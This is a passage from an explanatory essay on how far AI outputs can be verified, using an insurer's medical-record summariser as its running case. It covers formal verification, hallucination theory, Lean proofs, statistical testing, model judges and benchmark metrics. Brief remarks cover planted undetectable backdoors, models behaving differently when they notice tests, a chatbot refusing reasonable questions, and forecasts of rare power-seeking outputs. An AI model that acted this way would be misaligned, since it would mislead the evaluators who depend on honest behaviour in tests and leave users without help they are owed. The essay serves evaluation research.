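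A more thorough verifier splits the problem by the signs of a + b and a − b, and writes z in terms of the original inputs:

| a + b | a − b | z equals | Largest possible z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or zero | Positive or zero | 2a | 2 |
| Positive or zero | Negative | a + b | 2 |
| Negative | Positive or zero | a − b | 2 |
| Negative | Negative | 0 | 0 |

So z never exceeds 2, and four cases have proved the property for infinitely many inputs.

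A network with n ReLU units can have up to 2ⁿ cases to check. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. They worked on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 units and so up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Good verifiers rule out most cases without examining them, but there is no guarantee that they always can. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can plant some flaws that no efficient test will find.

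### Why Rice's theorem does not settle the question

In 1953, Henry Rice published a theorem about properties of what programs compute. It shows that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single program can decide, for every program it is given, whether that program has the property. People sometimes cite this theorem as proof that nobody can verify an AI system.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no program can decide whether every other program eventually stops. Suppose a program D could decide property P, and suppose a program that never stops lacks P. To find out whether some program Q stops, write a new program that first runs Q and then behaves like a program that has P. The new program has P exactly when Q stops, so D would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. (If a program that never stops has P, the same argument works for the opposite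 property.)

The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program. It also depends on programs that may run forever. A model with fixed weights and a limit on the length of its input and output always stops, and it has a finite number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. In principle a computer could run the model on each one and check the result, but the amount of computation required makes this impossible in practice.

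Undecidability can still arise when a model's outputs are themselves programs. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that no general method can decide whether a piece of code is secure, so anyone verifying a model that writes code must use an approximate check. Medical summaries aren't programs, and they are difficult to verify for other reasons.

### What verifiers could handle by 2026

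The best public measure of progress is the annual competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Each problem consists of a network, a set X, a property P and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Some of the original collision-avoidance problems had taken days or never finished. The 2026 competition allowed about two minutes for each.

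| Network | Weights | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Medical sentence filter | About 4,000 | Same label throughout a region around a sentence |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Acceptable turn advice over ranges of five measurements |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after small changes to an image |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small changes to an image |
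| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one and all 150,528 input values |

Each of the 24 problem sets in the main track was worth up to 100 points, so the winner, with a total of 2,344, must have settled at least some of the 18 VGG-16 problems by proof or counterexample. Vorobyov and Ilyushin completed a proof for the larger CIFAR-100 network by splitting its weights between two GPUs.

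Language models are transformers, but the transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model by current standards, has about 100,000 times as many weights.

The properties are also modest. Most of the image problems are about whether slight changes to one picture, already labelled by a person, could alter the network's answer. Nobody asks for a proof that the network recognises every picture of a cat, because nobody can define the set of all such pictures. Even the modest property often fails. One classifier trained to be easy to verify was right on 83.5% of ordinary test images, but the verifier could guarantee a correct and stable answer for only 66.0%.

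The medical sentence filter comes closest to the insurer's problem. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which the filter uses to sort the sentence into one of two classes. Its designers reworded a sentence in various ways, drew the smallest box containing the resulting points, and tried to prove that every point in the box gets the right label. Such a proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside the box.

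Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample. An early prototype did so 955 times and the winner once. The tool that came second, which two researchers built in two months mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had no recorded errors. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but running networks round their numbers, so a proof can fail to hold for them when an output is very close to the limit. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

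### Guarantees for one prompt

For language models of practical size, researchers have narrowed the problem to a single prompt. BEAVER, built by Wadhwa and colleagues, computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's response to that prompt will pass a given check. It starts from the empty response and repeatedly extends the most likely unfinished one, adding up probabilities. If the finished responses that pass have a total probability of 0.6, those that fail have 0.1, and the unfinished ones have 0.3, then the probability of passing is between 0.6 and 0.9. More searching shrinks that range.

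Wadhwa and colleagues applied this method to five open models with 4 to 70 billion weights, checking for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic language. With the same budget, it proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method based on sampling. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search that uses patterns in the model's internal values to steer toward harmful text. This search gives only a lower limit on the probability of harm, so it can prove that a prompt is dangerous but not that a prompt is safe.

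The vendor could try this on one claimant's record, but the search is much harder for a page of text than for a short answer. Suppose the summary has 500 tokens and the model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.9 at every step. No single summary can then have a probability above 0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²³, so a search through billions of complete summaries would leave nearly all the probability unresolved. A high failure rate is easier to prove than a low one. If the model is likely to write a false statement in its first line, the search can count every continuation as a failure without examining it. Omissions can't be counted this early, because the model could still add the missing fact until the summary ends.

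### Whether false output is unavoidable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can avoid false output altogether. They treat a model as a computable function that returns an answer to every prompt. They assume that each prompt has exactly one correct answer and count any other answer as a hallucination.

The argument lists the models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and the prompts as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It defines the correct answer to prompt sᵢ as some text that none of the models h₀ to hᵢ gives in response. Model h₅ is therefore wrong about s₅ and every later prompt, and each other model is wrong from the prompt with its own number onward. So for any list of models that a computer can generate, there is a computable version of the truth for which every model on the list is wrong on infinitely many prompts.

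The proof is valid but has little bearing on medical records. It defines a "truth" so that every listed model fails to match it, and nothing suggests that the facts about diabetes have this form. It also requires infinitely many prompts, while a system with a length limit can accept only finitely many. The theorem doesn't establish how often the summaries are wrong, which is what the insurer cares about.

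In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a minimum error rate for a model after its first stage of training, when its probabilities roughly match the training text. They divide plausible outputs into valid ones and errors. Calling the probable outputs valid and the improbable ones errors turns the model into a classifier. A model that generated few errors would be a good classifier, so if valid outputs are hard to tell from errors, the model must generate errors. Its error rate is at least twice the classifier's, apart from some correction terms that are usually small.

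This matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A summariser should do better because the facts are in the record it is given, although it can still misread them.

Kalai and colleagues reject the conclusion that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can abstain. They give the example of a program that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never states a falsehood, but Xu and colleagues' definition would count most of its abstentions as hallucinations. The two papers therefore disagree more about what counts as an error than about the mathematics.

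According to Kalai and colleagues, models keep guessing after further training because most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing never lowers the score. They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a stated level of confidence. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

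An assistant that abstains on every difficult record and refers it to a doctor may be perfectly truthful but save the insurer no work. A useful guarantee would have to limit the number of referrals as well as the number of errors.

### No agreed definition of a faithful summary

The results in both hallucination papers assume a rule that separates correct outputs from errors. A vendor that wanted to prove its summaries faithful would have to write that rule down, and every obvious way of writing it has problems.

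The vendor could require every statement in the summary to follow from the record, but a blank summary would meet that requirement. Records can also contradict themselves. If a 2019 letter lists diabetes as a diagnosis and a 2021 blood test rules it out, a summary could include either statement and still follow from the record. The vendor could also require the summary to include every fact that might change the outcome of the claim. Making that precise would take a formal rule for deciding claims from medical facts, and an insurer with such a rule could apply it directly to the records. Comparing the summary with a doctor's doesn't help much, because two good doctors would write different summaries.

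Wadhwa and colleagues face the same difficulty with harmful text, which they say has no complete formal specification, so their guarantees hold only relative to the chosen check. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, distinguishes two kinds of verification. "Semantic verification" would establish that a diagnosis is correct, and would require a formal description of the world. "Computational verification", the only kind Koomullil attempts, establishes only that an output satisfies a stated rule, given certain inputs.

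Narrow rules are still useful. If the record has a coded list of allergies, a program can check that the summary mentions each one. The vendor could prove that property completely, and the check might prevent some of the worst mistakes.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much more ambitious research programme with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that according to the world model the system meets the specification, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

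The best argument for the programme is that it doesn't require anyone to understand the neural network. The AI system can propose an action and a proof that the action is safe, and a small, trusted program can check the proof and block the action if the proof fails. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is extremely hard, so people could safely use a system far more capable than the checker. AI could also help write the world model and the specification for people to review. The world model doesn't have to be perfect. For a power grid, for example, engineers already know the physics well and can allow generous margins where they are unsure.

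Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof about a model of the world is only as good as the model. For the dangers that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, nobody has a sufficiently accurate model of human biology or could measure the starting conditions precisely enough to use one. I find no good answer to this objection in the insurer's case either

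, since a world model there would have to cover how doctors abbreviate their notes and how claims handlers read a page of text.

Formal proofs, one part of the programme, have since become faster to write. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, mathematicians expected a computer-checked proof of that theorem to take years, and the company's model Claude finished one in 11 days, proving 30,300 theorems along the way. Writing proofs may therefore stop being the bottleneck, but the world model and the specification remain as hard as Dickson described, at least outside engineering and mathematics.

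### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the most favourable case because its statements can be made completely precise. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the user writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in a formal language, including the obvious steps that people skip in ordinary proofs. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from earlier steps or from a few basic axioms.

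On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a proof by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is about Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions, and bounded linear operators, which are well-behaved rules for moving the points of such a space. It asks whether every such operator maps some closed subspace (a flat part of the space that includes its own limit points) into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude constructed an operator that has no such subspace, so the answer is no. The paper is five pages long and is accompanied by a Lean version.

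*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how Go Check Yourself independently rebuilt the proof from its source files and ran it through three separate checking programs, all of which accepted it. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and contained no "sorry", the placeholder that lets an author leave a step unproved. Using several checkers is sensible because a checker's kernel can have bugs. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions a bug that briefly let through a false disproof of another famous conjecture in summer 2026.

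The reader doesn't have to trust Claude, because the proof would be just as valid if an unknown model had written it on a compromised server. The reader therefore doesn't need remote attestation or a zero-knowledge proof of which weights ran. If the insurer could get its summaries in this form, it could ignore the vendor's hardware.

People still have to judge whether the statement in Lean is the one that mathematicians care about. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges in its own files that no machine checks whether the Lean statement matches the paper's. A separate document lists the differences between the two versions, such as the different kinds of limit used to obtain the operator and an extra factor of two in one Lean estimate.

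Small changes to a statement can change which problem a proof solves. Without the word "closed", the problem has the opposite answer, which is easy to prove. Applying the operator repeatedly to any nonzero point and taking all finite combinations of the results gives a collection that the operator keeps within itself and that is too small to fill the whole space. Go Check Yourself confirmed that Claude's proof fails when "closed" is removed, and proved the opposite result for that version. The kind of space also matters, because mathematicians had already found counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class, in the 1980s. A flawless Lean proof about Banach spaces would have been true but would have left the famous problem open.

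The reader has to inspect only the statement and its definitions. The Lean files for the invariant subspace problem run to 3,753 lines, but nobody has to read most of them to trust the result. Mathematicians have also spent decades agreeing on what "closed" and "Hilbert space" mean, but doctors and insurers have no comparable agreement about "faithful".

### Certificates for individual answers

In May 2026, Koomullil proposed using Lean for ordinary language-model systems by attaching certificates to individual answers. The certificates verify the calculations around the model, but not the model itself.

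For a summary, the process would begin with a language model that splits the text into separate claims, each with a weight. Another model compares every claim with every retrieved passage and scores how strongly the passage supports or contradicts it. Fixed thresholds then sort the claims into four groups:

| | Strong contradiction | No strong contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong support** | Contested | Supported |
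| **No strong support** | Contradicted | Unknown |

The system releases the answer only if the supported claims make up a large enough share of the total weight and the contested and contradicted claims make up a small enough share. Lean checks the sorting and the totals.

This improves on systems that measure only support. Koomullil gives the example of a clinical tool that reports 95% support for a recommendation even though a retrieved drug label contradicts one of the claims. In a trial on HotpotQA, a public set of questions that require evidence from several documents, the certificate detected every planted contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of answers. To detect them all, a simpler method based on text similarity had to wrongly block 26.6%. Koomullil had revised the hypotheses in earlier rounds, so the result needs repeating on new data, preferably medical records.

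The false claim that the claimant has diabetes could still pass. The scoring model has to interpret "mother diabetic, patient not" correctly, and Lean can't check whether it does. Even if it does, the false claim might be one of 20 equally weighted claims, which is 5% of the total, and a 10% threshold would let the summary pass. The procedure also starts from the claims in the summary, so it can't detect facts the summary omits.

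One of Koomullil's remedies could even create omissions. When an answer fails, the system can release the largest part that passes and record the rest in a log. If one letter reports a penicillin allergy and another denies it, the allergy claim is contested and might be removed. The claims handler would then read a certified summary that doesn't mention allergies, and could miss the conflict unless someone also checked the log.

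Koomullil acknowledges that the certificates rest on five assumptions that mathematics can't remove, including that the support scores are right and that the list of claims is complete. Each needs its own evidence, and Koomullil recommends testing the support scores every month. The proposal also includes an "assurance card" for each answer, with a verdict of certified, partial, residue or abstain. In May the card existed only as a specification, and the two worked examples used illustrative figures.

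Koomullil's trial on AI agents shows that a valid proof can still allow unsafe actions if its specification is incomplete. Before an agent could change a file, Lean had to prove that the action met conditions people had written in advance. The proofs relied on no axioms. The system blocked 67% of the planted unsafe actions and no harmless ones, while a simple list of forbidden patterns blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The system missed the other 33% because the written conditions didn't rule them out.

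## What testing outputs can establish

A vendor can test its summaries even if it can't prove they are faithful. It runs the assistant on a set of records, someone checks the summaries, and the vendor reports how many were wrong. How much the result shows depends on how many summaries the checker read, where the records came from and how often the checker makes mistakes.

### How much a clean test proves

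Suppose a doctor checks n summaries and finds no errors. Let p be the true error rate, meaning the share of all summaries that contain an error. If the trials are independent, the probability of a clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The last column below assumes the doctor takes 15 minutes per summary, which is quick for a 140-page record.

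| Summaries checked, all correct | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Doctor's time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 25 hours |
| 500 | 0.60% | 125 hours |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2,500 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 75,000 hours |

Supporting the claim "fewer than 1 error in 100,000" therefore takes about 300,000 clean trials, or roughly 40 years of one doctor's work.

To be likely to pass, the assistant also needs a true error rate much lower than the claimed one. If its true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, it would have only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 trials without an error. For a 90% chance, it would need a rate of about 1 in 3 million. A single error raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 63,000, and the vendor would have to keep testing to support the claim.

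The insurer may not need anything so strict. If its own staff made a serious mistake in 2% of the summaries they wrote by hand, 500 assistant summaries with no serious mistakes would be good evidence that the assistant makes them less often. Checking those 500 would be a reasonable use of three weeks of a doctor's time.

### What the formula takes for granted

The formula accounts only for the chance that a random sample is unrepresentative. It assumes that the vendor tested the same system it sells, that the test records are a random sample of those the assistant will process, that errors occur independently, that nobody is trying to cause them, and that the checker is always right.

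"The same system" includes the software around the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, using a proprietary harness (the software that connects a model to its task). It scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness. An attested test run could show which weights and harness produced a score, but the vendor could still change either one afterwards. Recent models also often notice that they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

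Real inputs can be hard to obtain. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation describes a test of a multinational insurer's public chatbot, which gives road-safety advice based on a document of about 200 pages. The testers, a firm called Verify-AI, could see only the chatbot's final answers. They sent it 10,000 ordinary questions, 100,000 on related matters that the document might not cover, and 50,000 hostile ones. A language model wrote the ordinary questions from passages of the document. Such questions are useful for testing whether the chatbot can use its source, but drivers don't write their questions from the document. The error rate therefore applies only to questions from that generator, and the testers would need a log of real questions to estimate the rate for drivers.

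Test results are not independent when the records resemble one another. Suppose the doctor's 500 summaries come from 10 clinics, 50 from each, and a clinic's odd abbreviations tend to cause the same error repeatedly. Survey statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of records per clinic and ρ measures how alike the results within a clinic are. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 5.9, so the 500 summaries provide about as much information as 85 independent ones. The upper limit on the error rate rises from 0.6% to about 3.5%. A vendor could avoid most of this increase by taking a few records from each of many clinics, which would take no more of the doctors' time.

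An adversary is a worse problem because no sample of ordinary records, however large, can rule out a successful attack. If a claimant can add a sentence to the record that reliably makes the assistant omit a pre-existing illness, the error rate on ordinary records is irrelevant to that claim. Verify-AI trained substitute models to imitate the chatbot and used them to search for effective attacks. If all 50,000 attacks had failed, the insurer would have learned that this search method rarely works, but an attacker might use a different one.

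### When the judge makes mistakes

Few vendors will pay for 75,000 hours of a doctor's time, so they usually have a language model judge the outputs. Suppose that 1% of the summaries contain an error. The judge catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the good summaries. It then reports an error rate of

0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0288

or 2.88%, nearly three times the truth. More than two-thirds of the summaries it flags are fine. The same judge would look excellent on a bad assistant: if 20% of the summaries contained errors, it would report 19.6%. So a judge that worked well on last year's model can badly misstate the error rate of a better one.

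The vendor can correct for this if it knows how often the judge is wrong. Let m be the measured rate, s the share of errors the judge catches, and f the share of good summaries it wrongly flags. Then m = ps + (1 − p)f, and solving for p gives

p = (m − f) / (s − f) = (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01

The trouble is that s and f are estimates too. Suppose the judge reads 10,000 summaries, and doctors have measured f on 500 good summaries and s on 100 bad ones. The variance (the square of the standard error) of the corrected rate is approximately

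Var(p) ≈ [Var(m) + (1 − p)² Var(f) + p² Var(s)] / (s − f)²

If s and f were known exactly, the 95% range for the true rate would be 0.6% to 1.4%. Including the uncertainty in s and f widens it to 0% to 2.4%. Almost all of the extra width comes from f, which could easily be 1% or 3% instead of 2%. Having the judge read another million summaries would hardly help. Having doctors confirm 10,000 good summaries would narrow the range to between 0.5% and 1.5%, but the judge was supposed to save them that work.

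A better plan is to have a doctor read only the summaries that the judge flags. In a test of 300,000 summaries with no errors, the judge would wrongly flag about 6,000, which a doctor could read in 1,500 hours. If the doctor clears them all, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/(0.9 × 300,000), or about 1 in 90,000. This is close to the original target, and the doctor would do only a fiftieth of the reading.

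However, the whole argument depends on the 90%. If the judge makes the same mistake as the assistant and reads "mother diabetic, patient not" as a diagnosis of diabetes, it catches no errors of that kind, and the doctor never sees them. The vendor should therefore also have doctors check some unflagged summaries, and should measure s on errors the assistant actually made, since planted errors may be easier to spot.

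Some testers use several judges. If three judges of this quality made mistakes independently, their majority vote would catch 97.2% of errors and wrongly flag only 0.12% of good summaries. The measured rate would be 1.09%, close enough to the true rate to need no correction. But language models learn from much of the same text, so they probably misread many of the same phrases, and the real gain would be smaller.

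Verify-AI concluded that model judges were workable but unreliable without further safeguards. As safeguards, it compared the judges with human annotators and favoured the most consistent ones. The comparison with annotators is more valuable, because a judge can be consistently wrong, for example by misreading the same abbreviation every time.

### What a "hallucination rate" measures

Published error rates need careful reading even when the judge is accurate. A much-quoted set comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose AA-Omniscience benchmark asks models factual questions. In November 2026, the firm gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, a "hallucination rate" of 59%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model it shows. It defines the rate as

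wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This formula leaves out correct answers. When GPT-6.2 Astra didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time and otherwise admitted that it didn't know or answered in part. The 59% is therefore not the share of all its answers that were false. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrong on the last would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

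Readers can use the benchmark's other scores to calculate how often a model is wrong overall. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong. For Gemini 4 Carbon, readers can calculate the percentage of wrong answers from its net score of 54 and its hallucination rate of 11%.

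| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | About 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | About 59% | About 5% | About 37% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, the penalty that Kalai and colleagues' formula gives for a confidence level of 50%. An insurer would probably want a much heavier penalty, because a claims handler can look up a missing fact but has no reason to check a false one.

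Artificial Analysis (2025) gave much the same reason for penalising wrong answers as Kalai and colleagues did. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero in the first round that year. The most accurate, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 53% of questions correctly. Its hallucination rate was 88%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 88% of the remaining questions, or about 41% of the total. The current leaders do far better, but the firm has since changed the questions, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

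The benchmark is fairly careful. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model answers 3,000 questions on 42 topics, once each, and another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades the answers. The firm keeps some questions private in case models have memorised the public ones. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points, so memorisation doesn't seem to have distorted the results.

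Other organisations use "hallucination rate" for different quantities. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first reported a rate of 4.2%. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of the announcement that within hours OpenAI changed this to 2% and lowered the figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described the changes as fixes to make the numbers its best estimate of performance. A few days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) published rates of 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

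Both sets of figures show the new model improving, but 2% and 51% can't measure the same thing. A vendor could truthfully advertise either number. The insurer should ask what the number is a percentage of, who wrote the questions and what the judge counted as an error.

### Error rates in summaries

AA-Omniscience also has little to do with the insurer's assistant, which is given the record and doesn't need to answer from memory. The MLCR-AA test, from the company Wisedocs, is much closer to the assistant's task. It has 60 questions about long, fragmented medical records of the kind that claims professionals review. Three models decide by majority vote whether each answer is complete and free of claims that contradict the record.

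The second half of that rule is narrower than faithfulness. If a record never mentions asthma, a statement that the claimant has asthma is unsupported but doesn't contradict the record. Sixty questions are also too few to support a strong claim about error rates, because a model that got every one right could still have an error rate of 4.9%. The test runs each question three times, which shows whether a model is consistent but doesn't add any new records.

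The information given to the judge also affects which errors it can detect. In Artificial Analysis's version of GDP.pdf, a benchmark of 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional documents, the judge receives the task, the answer and one criterion at a time, but not the source document. It can therefore check whether an answer contains an expected figure but can't detect an invented one that no criterion mentions. The firm's version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey is stricter. It checks each piece of work against its source documents and gives no credit if the work contains a material hallucination, however good the rest is. An insurer should want this kind of rule for medical summaries.

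In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Elham Asgari and colleagues, 2025), clinicians compared 450 machine-written notes, sentence by sentence, with transcripts of the consultations. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript didn't support. The clinicians classed 44% of these as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The notes also left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, but the clinicians considered most of these omissions minor.

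The 1.47% error rate is per sentence, and the average note had 29 sentences. If errors were independent, about 35% of notes would contain at least one (1 − 0.9853²⁹). Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, so fewer notes would be affected, but the worst would contain more errors. The insurer decides claims from whole summaries, so it needs the rate per summary. A vendor can make its system look better by truthfully reporting the rate per sentence, which is about 24 times lower if errors are independent.

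The study tested 18 configurations of prompts and procedures, and some did much better than others. The models were also older, so its rates do not predict how a current assistant would perform. Its method is more useful today than its rates because it counts omissions separately, grades errors by the harm they could do, and uses judges qualified to treat the patient.

### Deleting claims until the rest are probably true

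A vendor can use its test data to decide which statements to remove from a model's outputs, as well as to measure errors. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) adapts a statistical method called conformal prediction for this purpose. The method works with any model, including a rented one, because it uses only the model's outputs.

For the insurer's assistant, the procedure would first split each summary into separate claims and give each claim a confidence score. It would then delete every claim that scores below a threshold. A higher threshold deletes more claims, and a high enough one deletes them all.

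To choose the threshold, the vendor has doctors check n summaries against the underlying records. For each summary, the doctors find the lowest threshold such that everything left is correct at that threshold and at any stricter one. The vendor sorts these n values from lowest to highest and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate it will accept.

With 199 summaries and α = 0.1, this is the 180th value. The guarantee holds because, if the new record comes from the same source as the 199 old ones, its own safe threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 200 positions in the sorted list. It therefore has a 180/200, or 90%, chance of falling at or below the 180th value. If it does, the chosen threshold is safe for the new summary, and every claim left in it is correct.

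Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4. The share of outputs with no errors rose from 30% to 80% on a test that asks for short biographies, from 78% to 93% on general-knowledge questions, and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems. In all three cases, the outputs kept most of their original claims.

The guarantee depends very little on the model. It holds even when the confidence score is bad, although the software then has to delete more. But the method requires the old and new records to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A new hospital with different paperwork or a change in the kind of claims the insurer receives would break that condition.

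The 90% is also an average over all records. If four-fifths of claims are orthopaedic and one-fifth psychiatric, the vendor could meet the guarantee with 97.5% of orthopaedic summaries correct and only 60% of psychiatric ones. In *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods* (2024), Cherian, Gibbs and Candès adjust the guarantee to the topic, and can lower it for a difficult output instead of deleting most of the text. They tested this method on biographies and medical questions. For the insurer, a summary marked "70%" might be more useful than a nearly empty one marked "90%", if the claims handler treats the two differently.

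A stricter target needs more data, because the theorem doesn't allow α to be less than 1/(n + 1). An error rate of 1 in 100,000 would take at least 99,999 summaries that doctors had checked. Like Koomullil's certificates, the method also guarantees nothing about omissions and can cause them. An insurer that buys this guarantee should therefore ask for a second one that covers omissions of the facts it most needs.

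### Certifying a range

The simplest statistical certificate gives a range for the error rate of a fixed system. If a doctor finds 5 errors in 500 randomly chosen summaries of records from one source, the standard exact method (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 2.3%. The vendor could sign a statement that the system's error rate on records from that source lies in this range. Anyone with the 500 summaries and the doctor's notes could check the calculation.

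Chaudhary, Jain and Singh applied the idea to language models in *Quantitative Certification of Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*. They defined a large family of reading-comprehension questions with a program that generates them from a database of facts. They then drew questions at random and calculated an interval for the probability that a model answers a question from that family correctly. The program specifies the family exactly, so the certificate's coverage is clear. The insurer can't write a program that generates all future claimants, but it could define its family as "records received last quarter" and draw from those.

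The interval is valid only if the vendor fixes the sample size in advance. A vendor that recalculates after every 50 summaries and stops once the result looks good will report too low a rate, even if every judgment is right. Sequential methods correct for this by using wider intervals that stay valid whenever the tester stops. Verify-AI used a sequential method to test the insurer's chatbot, which took its staff about 38 hours and less than £1,000 of paid model use. Few of the methods in the earlier sections need so little time and money.

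The chatbot test shows, however, that an error rate can leave the errors unexplained. The testers often found hallucinations but had difficulty confirming them because they couldn't see which passages the chatbot had retrieved. Many of the apparent errors turned out to be refusals to answer reasonable questions. The insurer would want to make the chatbot more cautious to reduce hallucinations but less cautious to reduce these refusals, so a single error rate combining the two would have been almost useless.

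### Forecasting errors too rare to see

A test in which a model produces no unwanted outputs doesn't show how close it came to producing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) proposes estimating, for each test prompt, the probability that the model would produce an unwanted output, even if it never did so in the test. The paper focuses on the prompts with the highest probabilities, because those cause problems once millions of people use a model.

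Researchers found that the highest probability of an unwanted output from any one prompt grows predictably as the number of prompts increases. If q(n) is the highest probability among n prompts, then −ln q(n) falls roughly as a power of n. Suppose the highest probability that the assistant invents a diagnosis is about 1 in 9 million among 100 records (−ln q = 16) and about 1 in 3,000 among 10,000 records (−ln q = 8). Here −ln q halves when the number of records grows a hundredfold. If the pattern continues, −ln q will be 4 for a million records, and the record most likely to produce an invented diagnosis will have a 1.8% chance of doing so. A test of 10,000 summaries would very probably have found no invented diagnoses.

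Jones and colleagues made such forecasts for behaviours including giving instructions for dangerous chemicals and taking actions to gain power. The forecasts held for up to a thousand times more prompts than the researchers had tested. The insurer could similarly use a study of 1,000 records to make an informed estimate about a million, which clean test results at that scale could not provide.

Unlike the zero-failure bound, the forecast is an extrapolation, and it fails if the million records include a kind that was absent from the first thousand, such as scans of handwritten notes. Estimating tiny probabilities also requires either a huge number of repeated runs or the model's token probabilities, which providers of closed models don't always reveal. Someone must also name the unwanted output beforehand. "States that the patient has diabetes" is easy to score on a record that rules it out,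 but a forecast for that statement doesn't cover a missing allergy.

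## Experiments on reading a model's internal state

An assistant that writes "no known drug allergies" by default can still pass an output test in which few patients have allergies. Examining the model's internal state might reveal this default before it harms an allergic claimant. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that AI models' opacity keeps them out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses because nobody can fully set limits on their behaviour.

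### What there is to read

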